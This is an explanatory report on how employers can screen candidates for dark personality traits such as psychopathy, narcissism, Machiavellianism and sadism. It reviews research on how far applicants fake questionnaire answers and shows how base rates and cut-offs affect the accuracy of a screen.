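# Detecting dark personality traits in candidates who have reason to hide them

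## Dark traits, faking and screening: the basic ideas

Screening for dark personality traits means trying to find out, before an organisation appoints someone, whether that person is unusually callous, manipulative, grandiose or cruel. The research behind it took its present shape when Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, grouped narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy under one name and urged psychologists to study them together.

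In research on hiring, "high stakes" usually means that the candidate has a job to gain, and so more motive to improve their answers. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, treat it as settled that applicants describe themselves more favourably than people who already hold the job. Some jobs also raise the stakes for others, because the person hired could do harm that is hard to undo. A screening is high-stakes in the full sense when both conditions hold. Psychologists developed their measures of dark traits mostly on people for whom neither condition held: students earning course credit, paid survey-takers, and website visitors curious about their own scores.

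A screener can draw on six kinds of source. In a self-report questionnaire, candidates rate themselves on a list of statements. In an integrity test, they answer questions about honesty, theft and past misconduct, or about related traits. In an interview, an assessor questions the candidate and judges the replies. Informant reports are ratings by colleagues, subordinates or referees who know the candidate. Machine inference estimates a trait from the candidate's writing, speech, video or online behaviour. Records, such as court files and employment histories, document what the candidate has done.

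### The traits

In this research, narcissism means grandiosity, which includes an inflated sense of one's own importance, a feeling of entitlement and a wish to dominate. People high in it agree that others see them as born leaders. Machiavellianism is cold, calculating manipulation. The psychologist Richard Christie first measured it by turning statements from Machiavelli's books into a questionnaire. A typical item is that it is unwise to let others know your secrets. Psychopathy combines low empathy and low anxiety with impulsiveness and thrill-seeking. On one item, respondents report whether people often call them out of control. Everyday sadism is the enjoyment of causing or watching other people's suffering, and high scorers find it exciting to watch a fist-fight.

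A psychopathic person is indifferent to other people's suffering, while a sadistic person finds it attractive. Machiavellianism differs from psychopathy mainly in self-control, since Machiavellian people plan ahead and protect their reputations. The Dark Tetrad is the Dark Triad plus sadism. The four items above belong to the Short Dark Tetrad, a questionnaire of 28 statements, seven for each trait, that respondents rate from 1 to 5. *Psychometric Examination of the Proposed Specifiers for Conduct Disorder Self-Report* reproduces these items from a study of Brazilian adults.

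Most candidates could guess what such statements are for. In *Screening for Dark Personalities*, the questionnaire's developers tried to make respondents less defensive by printing a milder word for the trait above each group of items: "special" for narcissism, "crafty" for Machiavellianism, "wild" for psychopathy and "mean" for sadism. Average scores hardly differed from those of an earlier sample that saw no labels. But both samples were students with nothing at stake, so the comparison doesn't show how job applicants would respond.

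### Two ways of expressing size

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Among 660 students at the University of Winnipeg who filled in the Short Dark Tetrad, men scored higher than women on sadism (d = 1.07) and narcissism (d = 0.39). If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average man scored higher than about 86 per cent of the women on sadism and about 65 per cent on narcissism. Research on faking usually compares the average score of people answering honestly with that of people answering to win a job.

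The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two measurements go together across people. It runs from −1 to +1. At 0 the two have no straight-line relation, and at +1 one can be calculated exactly from the other. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with the other. Even a high correlation doesn't mean that two measurements capture the same thing. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, give the example of foot length and body weight, which correlate at about .82 in men and so share about two thirds of their variation. A test's criterion validity is the correlation between its scores and the later behaviour they should predict.

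Faking can affect d and r differently. Suppose five candidates have true callousness scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If each of them scores one point too low, the average drops by one point, but their order stays the same and the correlation between true and recorded scores is still 1. If only the most callous candidate fakes, and gets a 1 instead of a 5, the average drops by 0.8, but r falls to .24 and the person the screener was looking for ties for the lowest score. The size of d is therefore not enough to tell whether a test still works.

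*A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2006) makes the same argument using clothes as an example. Every candidate dresses up for an interview and every interviewer knows it, so this doesn't distort the comparison between candidates. Exaggerated job histories do, because some candidates exaggerate a great deal and the interviewer can't tell how much to discount.

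### One dark factor, and Honesty-Humility

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. Among the 245 students Paulhus and Williams tested, the correlations within the Dark Triad ran from .25 to .50, so the three traits overlap but are distinct. In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) explain the overlap by a single underlying disposition, which they call the dark factor, or D. It is the tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or even seeking harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. One such belief would be that people who get mistreated usually brought it on themselves.

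Moshagen and colleagues modelled D on the general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general ability that every test partly reflects. Similarly, each dark trait is, on this view, a particular form of D. A psychopathic person may hardly notice harm to others, a Machiavellian one notices and does not care, and a sadistic one gets satisfaction from it. To test this, Moshagen and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which every questionnaire item reflects both D and a factor specific to its trait. Across 118 items and 77,218 respondents, D accounted for 78 per cent of the variation that the items had in common. For the psychopathy items the figure was 92 per cent, and the remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

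These figures partly reflect how the items were chosen. Before this analysis, the researchers dropped 25 items that were only weakly related to the general factor. They had earlier removed psychopathy items about recklessness, such as avoiding dangerous situations, for the same reason. These choices suit a measure of D, but a screener worried about recklessness rather than ruthlessness will learn less from a D score than the name suggests.

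Several researchers have reached a rival conclusion, that what the dark traits share is simply low Honesty-Humility, so no new factor is needed. Honesty-Humility is one of six broad dimensions in the HEXACO model of personality, whose developers found them by studying the adjectives people use to describe one another. It is made up of sincerity, fairness, modesty and freedom from greed. People high in it deal fairly with others even when they could exploit them without fear of retaliation. People low in it flatter to obtain favours, are willing to cheat, and think themselves entitled to privileges. *Screening for Dark Personalities* keeps the four traits separate for measurement but favours placing all of them under this dimension.

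Horsten and colleagues, a group that includes the originators of D, tested whether D and low Honesty-Humility are the same in four studies with more than 2,500 participants. The two shared about 66 per cent of their variance, a correlation of roughly .81. Lack of empathy and a general distrust of others were more strongly related to D, while the wish for admiration correlated more strongly with low Honesty-Humility (r = .74) than with D (r = .58). D scores from 2014 were better at predicting people's self-rated psychopathy and spitefulness in 2018, and low Honesty-Humility scores were better at predicting grandiose narcissism.

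The difference was less clear in actual behavior. In one of the studies, 313 people divided points worth real money between themselves and a stranger, and could give up some of their own points to leave the stranger with less. D and low Honesty-Humility predicted this spite equally weakly (r = .16), although in theory D should have predicted it better. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a correlation of that size means that about 55 of every 100 people with above-average D would also be above average in spite, compared with 50 by chance. The participants had no job to gain by distorting their answers.

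### Scores, diagnoses and the PCL-R

Two of the traits, narcissism and psychopathy, began as clinical concepts. In 1979 Raskin and Hall adapted the concept of narcissistic personality disorder into a questionnaire for ordinary people. The self-report scale for psychopathy grew out of questions that distinguished people clinicians had identified as psychopathic from others. Both questionnaires measure degree, so everyone has some score, and no score marks the point where a person becomes "a narcissist" or "a psychopath". When researchers call students or employees "psychopaths" or "sadists", they generally mean high scorers.

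A personality disorder, in contrast, involves marked psychological dysfunction. People who score high on dark traits in ordinary samples show little of it. In the studies behind the Short Dark Tetrad, none of the four traits was associated with much personal distress, and narcissistic students reported better adjustment than others, but students high in sadism and psychopathy reported trouble in their relations with other people. A successful manager could therefore score very high on a dark trait without qualifying for a diagnosis, and good mental health is weak evidence that someone isn't callous.

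A trained rater scores Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) from an interview and the person's records. Paulhus and Williams call it the "gold standard" for measuring psychopathy. When a candidate has something to hide, this difference in method matters as much as the difference in severity, because a PCL-R rater can check the person's account against the records, while someone scoring a questionnaire has only the account. A short scale cannot replace such an assessment, and a high score on a short scale does not mean that the person would count as psychopathic on the PCL-R. Anyone who screens by questionnaire must also choose a cut-off score, which determines the base rate, meaning the proportion of candidates who count as "dark".

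### What counts as faking

People fake good when they deliberately give answers that make them look better than they believe they are. Impression management is the wider activity of controlling the impression others form. Some personality researchers use that term only for deliberate distortion, but in studies of organisations and here it also covers honest means. A candidate who chooses to talk about a real success is managing an impression, but would be faking only if the success were invented.

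Self-deception differs from both because the person believes the flattering description. Paulhus and Williams found signs of it in narcissism. They had students rate their familiarity with 90 people, events and things, a fifth of which did not exist, and compared the students' opinions of their own intelligence with their scores on an intelligence test. Students higher in narcissism claimed more knowledge than they had (r = .17) and overrated their intelligence (r = .24). Machiavellian students did neither. The effects are small, but they suggest that a grandiose candidate who claims to be an outstanding leader may be answering sincerely, a problem that no method of catching lies would solve.

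Deliberate faking also comes in degrees. Tett and Simonet distinguish fraudulent faking, in which candidates answer the opposite of what they believe about themselves, from exaggeration, in which they overstate what they believe is true. Other candidates hardly consult their view of themselves and give the answer they think the employer wants, which is not always the most virtuous one. Levashina and Campion cite a question about whether one can handle seeing someone suffer. Most people trying to look good would say no, but an applicant for a nursing job would do better to say yes. Candidates fake to match their idea of the job, so those who think it rewards toughness may have less reason to hide a hard streak.

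Some psychologists doubt that faking is a problem at all. Robert Hogan and his colleagues hold that people always present the identity they want others to see, on a test as at work, so there is no "real" self that an answer could misrepresent. On this view, a person who can convey friendliness on a questionnaire will probably convey it to customers too. Tett and Simonet disagree, arguing that a test should measure the trait it names, even if some other quality that helps people fake also predicts good performance. Their objection is especially strong for dark traits, because a callous person who can keep up a kind reputation for years is exactly the candidate a screener needs to recognise.

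### Willingness, ability and opportunity

Levashina and Campion propose that faking depends on willingness, capacity and opportunity. Willingness covers the candidate's motives and character, including their integrity and how likely they think they are to get caught. Capacity, or ability, consists of verbal and social skill, intelligence, and knowledge of what the assessor is trying to measure. Opportunity depends on the assessment. A loose conversation with a single interviewer, or a question whose answer nobody can verify, leaves more room for faking than a structured interview about past events.

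The model multiplies willingness, ability and opportunity to fake, so if any one is absent, faking will not usually occur. If each is rated from 0 to 1 for illustration, a candidate with .9 for willingness, .9 for ability and .1 for opportunity scores .08, while one with .5 on all three scores .125. The paper is a theoretical proposal with 19 propositions for others to test, and it borrows the multiplication from models of job performance. The three factors are better supported than the exact formula. The model covers whether candidates fake, not whether they get away with it. A reference check after the interview may expose a lie, but it will discourage lying only if the candidate expects it.

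For dark traits, it matters to separate willingness, ability and opportunity to fake because each needs different evidence, and later sections treat them separately. People low in Honesty-Humility are willing to fake almost by definition, since they flatter and cheat to get what they want. They may not be good at it, though, so their ability has to be tested. The screener controls the opportunity, which is large in a questionnaire made up of transparent statements about oneself and almost absent in a ten-year-old court record.

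## Deciding what to screen for and how accurate a screen must be

Before choosing a test, a screener has to decide whether to look for a single trait such as psychopathy, the dark factor D, or past harmful conduct such as fraud or bullying. A trait is only a tendency, so it matters to an employer only as far as it predicts what people do. Past conduct is actual harm, but it leaves evidence only if someone noticed and recorded it.

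### How well dark traits predict behaviour at work

Most research on this question looks at job performance and at counterproductive work behaviour, meaning deliberate acts that hurt an organisation or its people, such as theft, sabotage and bullying. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 participants. The table gives the average correlations it found, with estimates in brackets of what they would be if the measurements contained no random error. Screeners work with imperfect scores, so the figures outside the brackets are closer to what they could expect.

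| Trait | Job performance | Counterproductive behaviour | Participants (counterproductive behaviour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.06 (−.07) | .20 (.25) | 2,546 |
| Narcissism | −.02 (−.03) | .35 (.43) | 2,708 |
| Psychopathy | −.08 (−.10) | .06 (.07) | 6,058 |

The three traits together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in job performance, but they predicted misconduct better. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the correlation for narcissism means that about 61 of every 100 people with above-average narcissism would also be above average in misconduct. For psychopathy it would be 52, barely better than chance. The narcissism result comes from nine studies whose results varied widely, and O'Boyle and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere from .03 to .66 depending on the setting.

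The best-fitting formula combining the three scores explained 16 per cent of the variation in misconduct, but it counted psychopathy in a candidate's favour. O'Boyle and colleagues think this is most likely a statistical side effect that can appear when a weak predictor overlaps heavily with stronger ones. They argue against hiring psychopathic people on this basis.

The result for psychopathy may also be weak because many of the samples came from police forces, prisons and the military. These employers often turn away their most worrying applicants, which narrows the range of scores and tends to lower the correlation. O'Boyle and colleagues did not correct for this.

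They also found that psychopathy had a weaker link with misconduct in jobs that carried authority, and they offered two explanations. Psychopathic people who reach such positions may control their impulses better than other psychopathic people. Or they may do harm that the usual questions about theft and time-wasting don't cover, such as a police officer provoking a suspect in order to use force. If the second explanation is right, the weak correlation doesn't mean that psychopathic people do less harm in powerful jobs.

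A newer meta-analysis, *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025), pooled 166 samples with 49,350 participants and concluded, in contrast, that psychopathy substantially worsens performance, reduces voluntary helpfulness and increases misconduct. The effects were mostly stronger for secondary psychopathy, the impulsive, hostile and easily upset form, than for primary psychopathy, the cold, fearless and calculating form. They also varied with age, length of service and rank. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the studies appeared between 2008 and 2024, so the meta-analysis leaves out the decades of older police studies that influenced the 2012 estimate. The results are associations and do not prove that psychopathy causes the misconduct.

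Recent estimates of how strongly psychopathy correlates with workplace misconduct differ widely. *Associations of HEXACO and dark traits with power and gender harassment*, a study of Japanese employees, cites a pooled correlation of .19 with misconduct against the organisation. In *Validation of the Italian version of the Dark Tetrad at Work scale*, psychopathy correlated at .59 with misconduct against the organisation and .56 with misconduct against people. The correlations for sadism were .54 and .64 respectively. For bullying in particular, Sui, Malik and colleagues note in *Dark Triad traits and workplace bullying* that it remains unclear which personality traits consistently predict who bullies.

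The higher figures probably overstate how well the questionnaires predict misconduct. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine*, a review of research on the Dark Triad in organisations, found that most studies survey people once and rely on their own reports. Someone who admits to callousness is more likely to admit to bullying in the same survey, but a job applicant has reason to admit to neither. Some dark-trait questionnaires also include questions about arrests or fights. The measure of misconduct may include them too, in which case part of the correlation comes from asking the same question twice.

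Narcissism is the least consistent predictor. It was the strongest of the three in 2012, but in the Italian study it had no reliable link with misconduct against people and a slight negative link with misconduct against the organisation. Narcissistic employees in that study also rated themselves as more committed and more helpful. Narcissism hardly correlated with the other dark traits there, so the Italian items may capture confidence and ambition more than entitlement. A screener who rejects people for high narcissism should therefore check the wording of the items, because two scales with the same name can have opposite relationships with misconduct.

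### A single trait, the dark factor or past conduct

Screening for one trait assumes that the questionnaire measures that trait and not related ones. *The Latent Structure of the Dark Triad* (Persson, 2019) argues that this assumption fails for Machiavellianism. Persson took items from seven Machiavellianism questionnaires and compared the resulting pattern with experts' descriptions of a typical Machiavellian, psychopath and narcissist. The pattern resembled the descriptions of the psychopath and the narcissist more than that of the Machiavellian. In the Short Dark Triad, a widely used questionnaire, a model that merged Machiavellianism with psychopathy fitted the answers about as well as one that separated them.

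Persson also found that the Machiavellianism items may be milder than the psychopathy items. More people will agree that flattery is useful than that they enjoy taking revenge, even if both answers reflect the same disposition, just as more people pass an easy arithmetic test than a hard one that measures the same ability. This could explain why the two scales correlate differently with other things.

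O'Boyle and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that Machiavellianism and psychopathy are separate traits, because they considered the correlation between them, which they estimated at .59 after correcting for measurement error, too low for the two to be the same. Even so, a screener cannot count on a Machiavellianism scale to find the patient schemer described in textbooks. O'Boyle and colleagues also say that these scales measure willingness to manipulate people, not skill at it.

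Measuring D avoids having to tell similar traits apart, but D leaves out recklessness. Roth and Klehe found that the impulsive form of psychopathy was usually the form more strongly linked to trouble at work, so a screener worried about rash decisions would need a separate measure of impulsiveness. Ordinary personality traits can also add information. In the Japanese study, the six HEXACO dimensions explained 3 per cent of the variation in supervisors' bullying tendencies, and 10 per cent for gender harassment, beyond what the Dark Triad and background characteristics such as age explained.

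Other people can check a candidate's past conduct, and the candidate can dispute a specific accusation more easily than a personality score. But a clean record is weak evidence of good character when few wrongdoers get caught. A young candidate has had little time to do harm, and a senior one may have had the power to suppress complaints. Records also reflect what an earlier employer chose to punish.

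Screening for a post in which one person could do great harm is meant to prevent that person from seriously harming others for their own ends. Traits and past conduct are only evidence of how likely such harm is. Research on work behaviour mostly covers ordinary misconduct, such as theft and bullying, so it only indirectly supports claims about rare and catastrophic abuse.

### How common the trait is

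The base rate, or the share of candidates who have the trait, matters as much as the quality of the test. O'Boyle and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologists Paul Babiak and Robert Hare that 3.5 per cent of top executives score very high on standard measures of psychopathy. They also cite an estimate that as many as three million employees and employers could be fully psychopathic. If that refers to the American workforce, which then numbered roughly 150 million, it comes to about 2 per cent.

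These percentages depend on the cut-off the researcher chooses. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off 2.3 standard deviations above the average makes 1 per cent of a population "psychopathic". In the same population, a cut-off at 1.75 standard deviations makes it 4 per cent, and one at about 1.0 makes it 15 per cent. A figure from a short self-report scale with a low cut-off is therefore not comparable with one from the PCL-R.

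Small samples also add uncertainty. If 7 out of 200 managers exceed a cut-off, the estimate is 3.5 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 7 per cent through chance alone. Applicants may also differ from the people already in post, since a job that offers power or money may attract more people who want to exploit it.

### What a positive result means

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 40 of them (4 per cent) have the trait. The screen has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, so it flags 32 of the 40 and misses 8. Its specificity is 90 per cent, so it passes 864 of the other 960 and wrongly flags 96. The positive predictive value is therefore 32 out of 128, or 25 per cent, which means three out of four flagged candidates do not have the trait. The table shows how the same screen performs at different base rates.

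| Base rate | Have the trait | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 4% | 40 | 32 | 8 | 96 | 25% |
| 15% | 150 | 120 | 30 | 85 | 59% |

The reason is easiest to see in odds. A person with the trait is eight times as likely to be flagged as a person without it (80 per cent against 10 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds of having the trait by eight. At a base rate of 4 per cent, the odds before the test are 1 to 24. After a flag they are 8 to 24, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25 per cent. For half the flagged candidates to have the trait, a screen with the same sensitivity would have to pass about 97 per cent of people without it instead of 90.

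A screen with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. If the organisation chose at random from all 1,000 candidates, it would have a 1 in 25 chance of appointing someone with the trait. Choosing at random from the 872 who passed would reduce that chance to 1 in 109. Real selection is not random, and the benefit would shrink if people with the trait did unusually well at the later stages.

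The base case also assumes an optimistic level of accuracy. If scores follow a bell curve, people with the trait would have to score about 2.1 standard deviations above everyone else on average to produce these figures, twice the gap between men and women on sadism in the student sample described earlier. Faking would lower the sensitivity further, since people with the most to hide have the most reason to change their answers.

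Predicting conduct is harder still. Suppose the screener again flags 128 people out of 1,000, but the target is the 40 who will behave worst. Flagging people at random would catch about 5 of the 40. On bell-curve assumptions, a score that correlates with misconduct at .06, the 2012 figure for psychopathy, would catch about 6. A score that correlates at .35 would catch about 14, and one that correlates at .56, the figure from the Italian study, would catch about 21. All of these are well below the 32 caught in the base case.

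### Weighing a wrong rejection against a missed case

The right cut-off depends on how bad each mistake is. In the base case, rejecting everyone who is flagged turns away three candidates without the trait for each one who has it. That is worth doing if a missed case is more than three times as bad as a wrong rejection. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a missed case would have to be about 12 times as bad. At 15 per cent, rejecting everyone flagged would be justified even if a missed case were somewhat less bad than a wrong rejection.

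For most jobs, a candidate who is wrongly rejected loses a salary and a career step, and the employer loses a good worker. If the screen misses someone with dark traits, the employer usually finds out and can dismiss them after limited damage. In a post with very great power, however, the harm may be irreversible and the person may be able to block their own removal, so a missed case could be hundreds of times worse than a wrong rejection.

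Lowering the cut-off catches more people with the trait, but each extra one caught means wrongly flagging more candidates than the last. In the base case, lowering it until the screen catches 38 of the 40 would raise the number of wrongly flagged candidates from 96 to about 304, assuming bell-curve scores. That is 208 more wrong rejections for 6 more correct ones, or about 35 for each. If the post is filled at random from those who pass, the chance of appointing someone with the trait falls from 1 in 109 to about 1 in 330. That reduction may justify the extra wrong rejections for a post that could affect millions of people, but it is hard to defend for a middle manager.

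Of the 872 people who pass at the original cut-off, 8 have the trait, or one for every 108 who don't. By the same reasoning, if missing a case were more than 108 times as bad as a wrong rejection, it would be better to reject those who passed as well, and nobody would get the job. An organisation in that position needs better evidence about each candidate, or has to give the post less power so that a mistake does less harm. It can also treat a flag as a reason to investigate, which makes a low cut-off much less harmful, provided the investigators don't take the flag as proof.

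The harm a low cut-off does to innocent candidates also depends on how many other employers use it. A candidate can bear one wrong rejection among many applications. But if every employer in a field uses the same questionnaire, the same people will tend to fail each time, and a score meant to protect one powerful post could shut them out of a profession. The harm would also fall more heavily on men. Given the sex difference in sadism found among the Winnipeg students, a cut-off that flagged 10 per cent of women would flag about 42 per cent of men. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in the trait, but with a cut-off that low, most of the men flagged would not be sadistic to any degree that matters for the job.

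## How far candidates can change their scores on dark trait questionnaires

The accuracy figures in the previous section hold only if candidates answer as they would with nothing at stake. Psychologists check this in two ways. In an instructed-faking experiment, volunteers answer honestly or as if they were trying to get a job. In an applicant comparison, researchers compare the scores of real applicants with those of people who have nothing to gain.

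### The questionnaires

The Dirty Dozen has 12 blunt statements, four for each trait of the Dark Triad. For example, respondents rate how well being callous, or manipulating others to get their way, describes them. The Short Dark Triad, the forerunner of the Short Dark Tetrad, has 27 statements. Jones (2017) notes that in direct comparisons, the Short Dark Triad tends to have higher validity than the Dirty Dozen and to match the older, longer questionnaires more closely.

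Levenson's Self-Report Psychopathy Scale measures only psychopathy. A 19-item version covers egocentricity (not caring about the losers in life's competition), callousness (not minding whether one hurts others) and antisocial tendencies (repeatedly getting into the same kinds of trouble). The first two correspond roughly to primary (cold) psychopathy and the third to secondary (impulsive) psychopathy.

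Employers can also buy the Hogan Development Survey, a questionnaire with 11 scales for traits that can damage a career. Its "Bold" scale measures a trait similar to narcissism, and its "Mischievous" scale measures one similar to psychopathy. None of the experiments described below used this survey, so their results apply to it only as far as its statements resemble those in the questionnaires they used.

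### What people do when they imagine applying for a job

*How much can people fake on the dark triad?* (Walker, Double and colleagues, 2022) reviewed experiments that told people to fake their answers to Dark Triad questionnaires. It found 13 for psychopathy, four for Machiavellianism and two for narcissism, enough for a reliable average only for psychopathy. People who tried to look good scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on psychopathy than people who answered honestly. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trying to look good scored lower than about 66 per cent of the honest group.

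Scores fell by 0.56 for primary psychopathy and 0.96 for secondary psychopathy. Both falls are larger than the overall figure, probably because the three averages draw on different sets of experiments. Results for narcissism and Machiavellianism conflicted, and several scores moved in the opposite direction to what the reviewers expected.

Two of the reviewers then ran a larger experiment. Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, randomly assigned 834 psychology undergraduates to six groups. Three groups rated themselves and three rated a friend. Students could distort their friend's scores about as much as their own. Of those who rated themselves, 143 answered honestly, 147 imagined that the questionnaire was part of the selection for a job they really wanted, and 132 imagined a job they wanted to avoid. The instructions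 did not tell anyone to fake, so the students decided how much to do so. The table compares the scores of those who wanted the job with those of the honest group.

| Scale | Example of what it asks about | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable narcissism (Pathological Narcissism Inventory) | Hiding one's needs for fear of seeming needy | −1.22 |
| Antisocial tendencies (Levenson) | Repeatedly getting into the same trouble | −1.16 |
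| Psychopathy (Dirty Dozen) | Being callous or insensitive | −0.85 |
| Machiavellianism (Dirty Dozen) | Manipulating others to get one's way | −0.62 |
| Narcissism (Dirty Dozen) | Seeking prestige or status | −0.52 |
| Callousness (Levenson) | Taking care not to hurt others (agreeing lowers the score) | −0.30 |
| Egocentricity (Levenson) | Not caring about life's losers | −0.27 |
| Grandiose narcissism (Pathological Narcissism Inventory) | Being able to talk one's way out of trouble | −0.10 |
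| Machiavellianism (Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory) | Working hard towards one's goals | +1.42 |

The differences for callousness, egocentricity and grandiose narcissism were too small to pass Walker and MacCann's strict test for chance findings. The other differences match what an employer would probably like or dislike. Students hid neediness, trouble and callousness, but saw little reason to hide skill at talking their way out of things.

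Scores on the two Machiavellianism scales moved in opposite directions because the scales define the trait differently. The Dirty Dozen's questions are openly about manipulation. The Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory measures the trait through ordinary personality traits, including self-discipline, competence and ambition, which job seekers like to display. Rejecting its high scorers would therefore tend to exclude the candidates who were trying hardest to look like good employees. With the averages and spreads that Walker and MacCann report, a cut-off that flagged 10 per cent of the students who answered honestly would flag about 47 per cent of those who wanted the job.

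Serbian participants showed a similar pattern on the Short Dark Tetrad. In *Fake Good in the Dark Tetrad*, Dinic and Boskovic (2026) had 104 adults fill it in twice, once honestly and once as if for a job selection test, in random order. Psychopathy and sadism scores fell, narcissism scores rose and Machiavellianism scores stayed about the same. The sample was small and mostly young women, so the result needs repeating, but Dinic and Boskovic could measure how each person's scores changed, which Walker and MacCann couldn't do by comparing separate groups.

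Narcissism scores rose on the Short Dark Tetrad and fell on the Dirty Dozen. The Short Dark Tetrad includes a statement about being seen as a born leader, which sounds like a qualification, while the Dirty Dozen includes one about craving status, which sounds like vanity. The Short Dark Tetrad's Machiavellianism statements are also milder, since keeping one's secrets can pass for discretion. *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study, relays two explanations from the researchers for the unchanged Machiavellianism scores. Participants may have seen nothing to hide in strategic planning, or they may already have been masking themselves in the honest condition.

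In all three studies, people hid traits that sounded impulsive or unstable more than traits that sounded cold but competent. This is a problem for employers because Roth and Klehe mostly found stronger links to trouble at work for the impulsive form of psychopathy.

### What an imagined job can and cannot show

An instructed-faking experiment shows how far people can change their questionnaire scores. Participants are randomly assigned to imagine applying for a job or to a comparison group, so the difference between the groups must come from the instructions. The experiment also shows which statements people think an employer wants to hear. It doesn't show how many real candidates would go as far, since they may fear getting caught or have scruples that don't arise when the job is imaginary.

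People told to imagine a job may start thinking about how they behave at work instead of in general, which could change their answers without any faking. Röhner, Degro and colleagues (2025), in *A Registered Report to Disentangle the Effects of Frame of Reference*, tested this by giving 309 people the same personality scales four times, with and without the imagined job, and with and without wording that referred to work. Imagining the job made people think slightly more about work, but this explained almost none of the change in their scores. The change seems to come from faking, as researchers had assumed.

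In the same experiment, scores unexpectedly changed little on Honesty-Humility, the trait closest to the opposite of the dark factor. With ordinary wording, its average rose from 3.74 to 3.77 on a five-point scale when people imagined the job. That is about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 for Conscientiousness. The participants may have doubted that employers reward modesty. Röhner and colleagues suggest that very high Honesty-Humility could even be a handicap at work, and the average fell to 3.61 when the statements referred to work and no job application was involved. However, the changes were modest on all the scales, so the experiment doesn't show that a person with a strong motive wouldn't raise their Honesty-Humility score.

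The averages also understate how far high scorers can lower their scores. On the Dirty Dozen, Walker and MacCann's honest students averaged 1.87 for psychopathy, where the lowest possible score is 1. That left little room to look better, and students who wanted the job used about 60 per cent of it, averaging 1.33. Those who wanted to avoid the job had much more room to raise their scores and averaged 4.50. A person who honestly scored 4 could drop three points, more than four standard deviations, by denying every statement.

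Such a person would have scored three standard deviations above that class's average. If scores followed a bell curve, a group of 143 would usually contain nobody like that. The experiments therefore measure how much ordinary people can improve scores that are already good, and provide little evidence about the few people a screener most wants to find.

### Real applicants

The most direct evidence on dark traits in real applicants comes from *The Measurement Invariance of the Short Dark Triad*, which compared the answers of 457 applicants and 592 other people. Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire works the same way in two groups, so two equally callous people will tend to get the same score whether or not they are applying for a job.

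The researchers tested this for single statements and for whole scales. On more than half of the 27 statements, an applicant and a non-applicant with the same level of the trait would tend to answer differently. Across whole scales, the same statements grouped together for applicants and non-applicants (configural invariance held), but they did not reflect their traits equally strongly in both groups (metric invariance did not hold).

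A made-up example shows why the second failure matters. Suppose that, among people with nothing at stake, callous respondents rate a statement about revenge two points higher than kind ones. Among applicants, nearly everyone denies wanting revenge, and the gap shrinks to half a point. Ratings of the statement are still related to callousness, but a one-point difference now represents a much larger difference in callousness. A publisher's cut-off, worked out on volunteers, would then be wrong for applicants, and the correlations between the questionnaire and misconduct might be wrong too.

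The result doesn't prove that the applicants faked, because people who apply for a particular job may differ from other people in many ways. Comparing separate groups also can't show which individuals changed their answers. Some research on the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) can show such changes because it tests the same applicants twice.

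*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) pooled 33 studies and found that applicants scored higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness (d = 0.45) and emotional stability (d = 0.44), but only slightly higher on openness (d = 0.13) and extraversion (d = 0.11). The ranking of these differences changed considerably for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants adjust their answers to the job.

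*Testing personality in student selection* (Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer, 2025) reports on 448 applicants to teacher training in Austria. They filled in a short questionnaire in a voluntary online study that had no bearing on their admission, then later answered the same items in the admission exam. Their scores for emotional stability rose by about 0.9 standard deviations, but their scores for the other four traits rose by only 0.19 to 0.33. So real stakes can produce a shift as large as those in the laboratory, at least on a trait where a low score sounds alarming. The true shifts may be larger, because some applicants may already have been polishing their answers in the voluntary study, where their scores were about half a standard deviation above those of a comparison group of students.

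Weissenbacher and colleagues also tried to predict who would raise their scores most. Age, gender, intelligence, personality and motivation together explained less than 7 per cent of the differences between applicants on any trait. A screener therefore can't use these factors to work out how much to adjust each candidate's score.

### A lower average and a changed order

If the scores of people with the trait follow a bell curve, and a cut-off flags 80 per cent of them when they answer honestly, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations below their average score. If they all lower their scores by 0.40 standard deviations, the figure from the 2022 meta-analysis, their average falls to 0.44 above the cut-off, which then flags 67 per cent of them. If they lower their scores by 0.85, as the students did on the Dirty Dozen's psychopathy scale, their average is almost exactly at the cut-off, which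 then flags about 50 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the scores stay bell-shaped and equally spread out, that the cut-off stays the same, and that people with the trait lower their scores as much as the average volunteer. The last assumption is the weakest, because high scorers have more room to lower their scores. The result also depends on whose standard deviation is used. If the scores of people with the trait vary only half as much as the volunteers' scores, a fall of 0.40 volunteer standard deviations would leave about 52 per cent of them flagged instead of 67.

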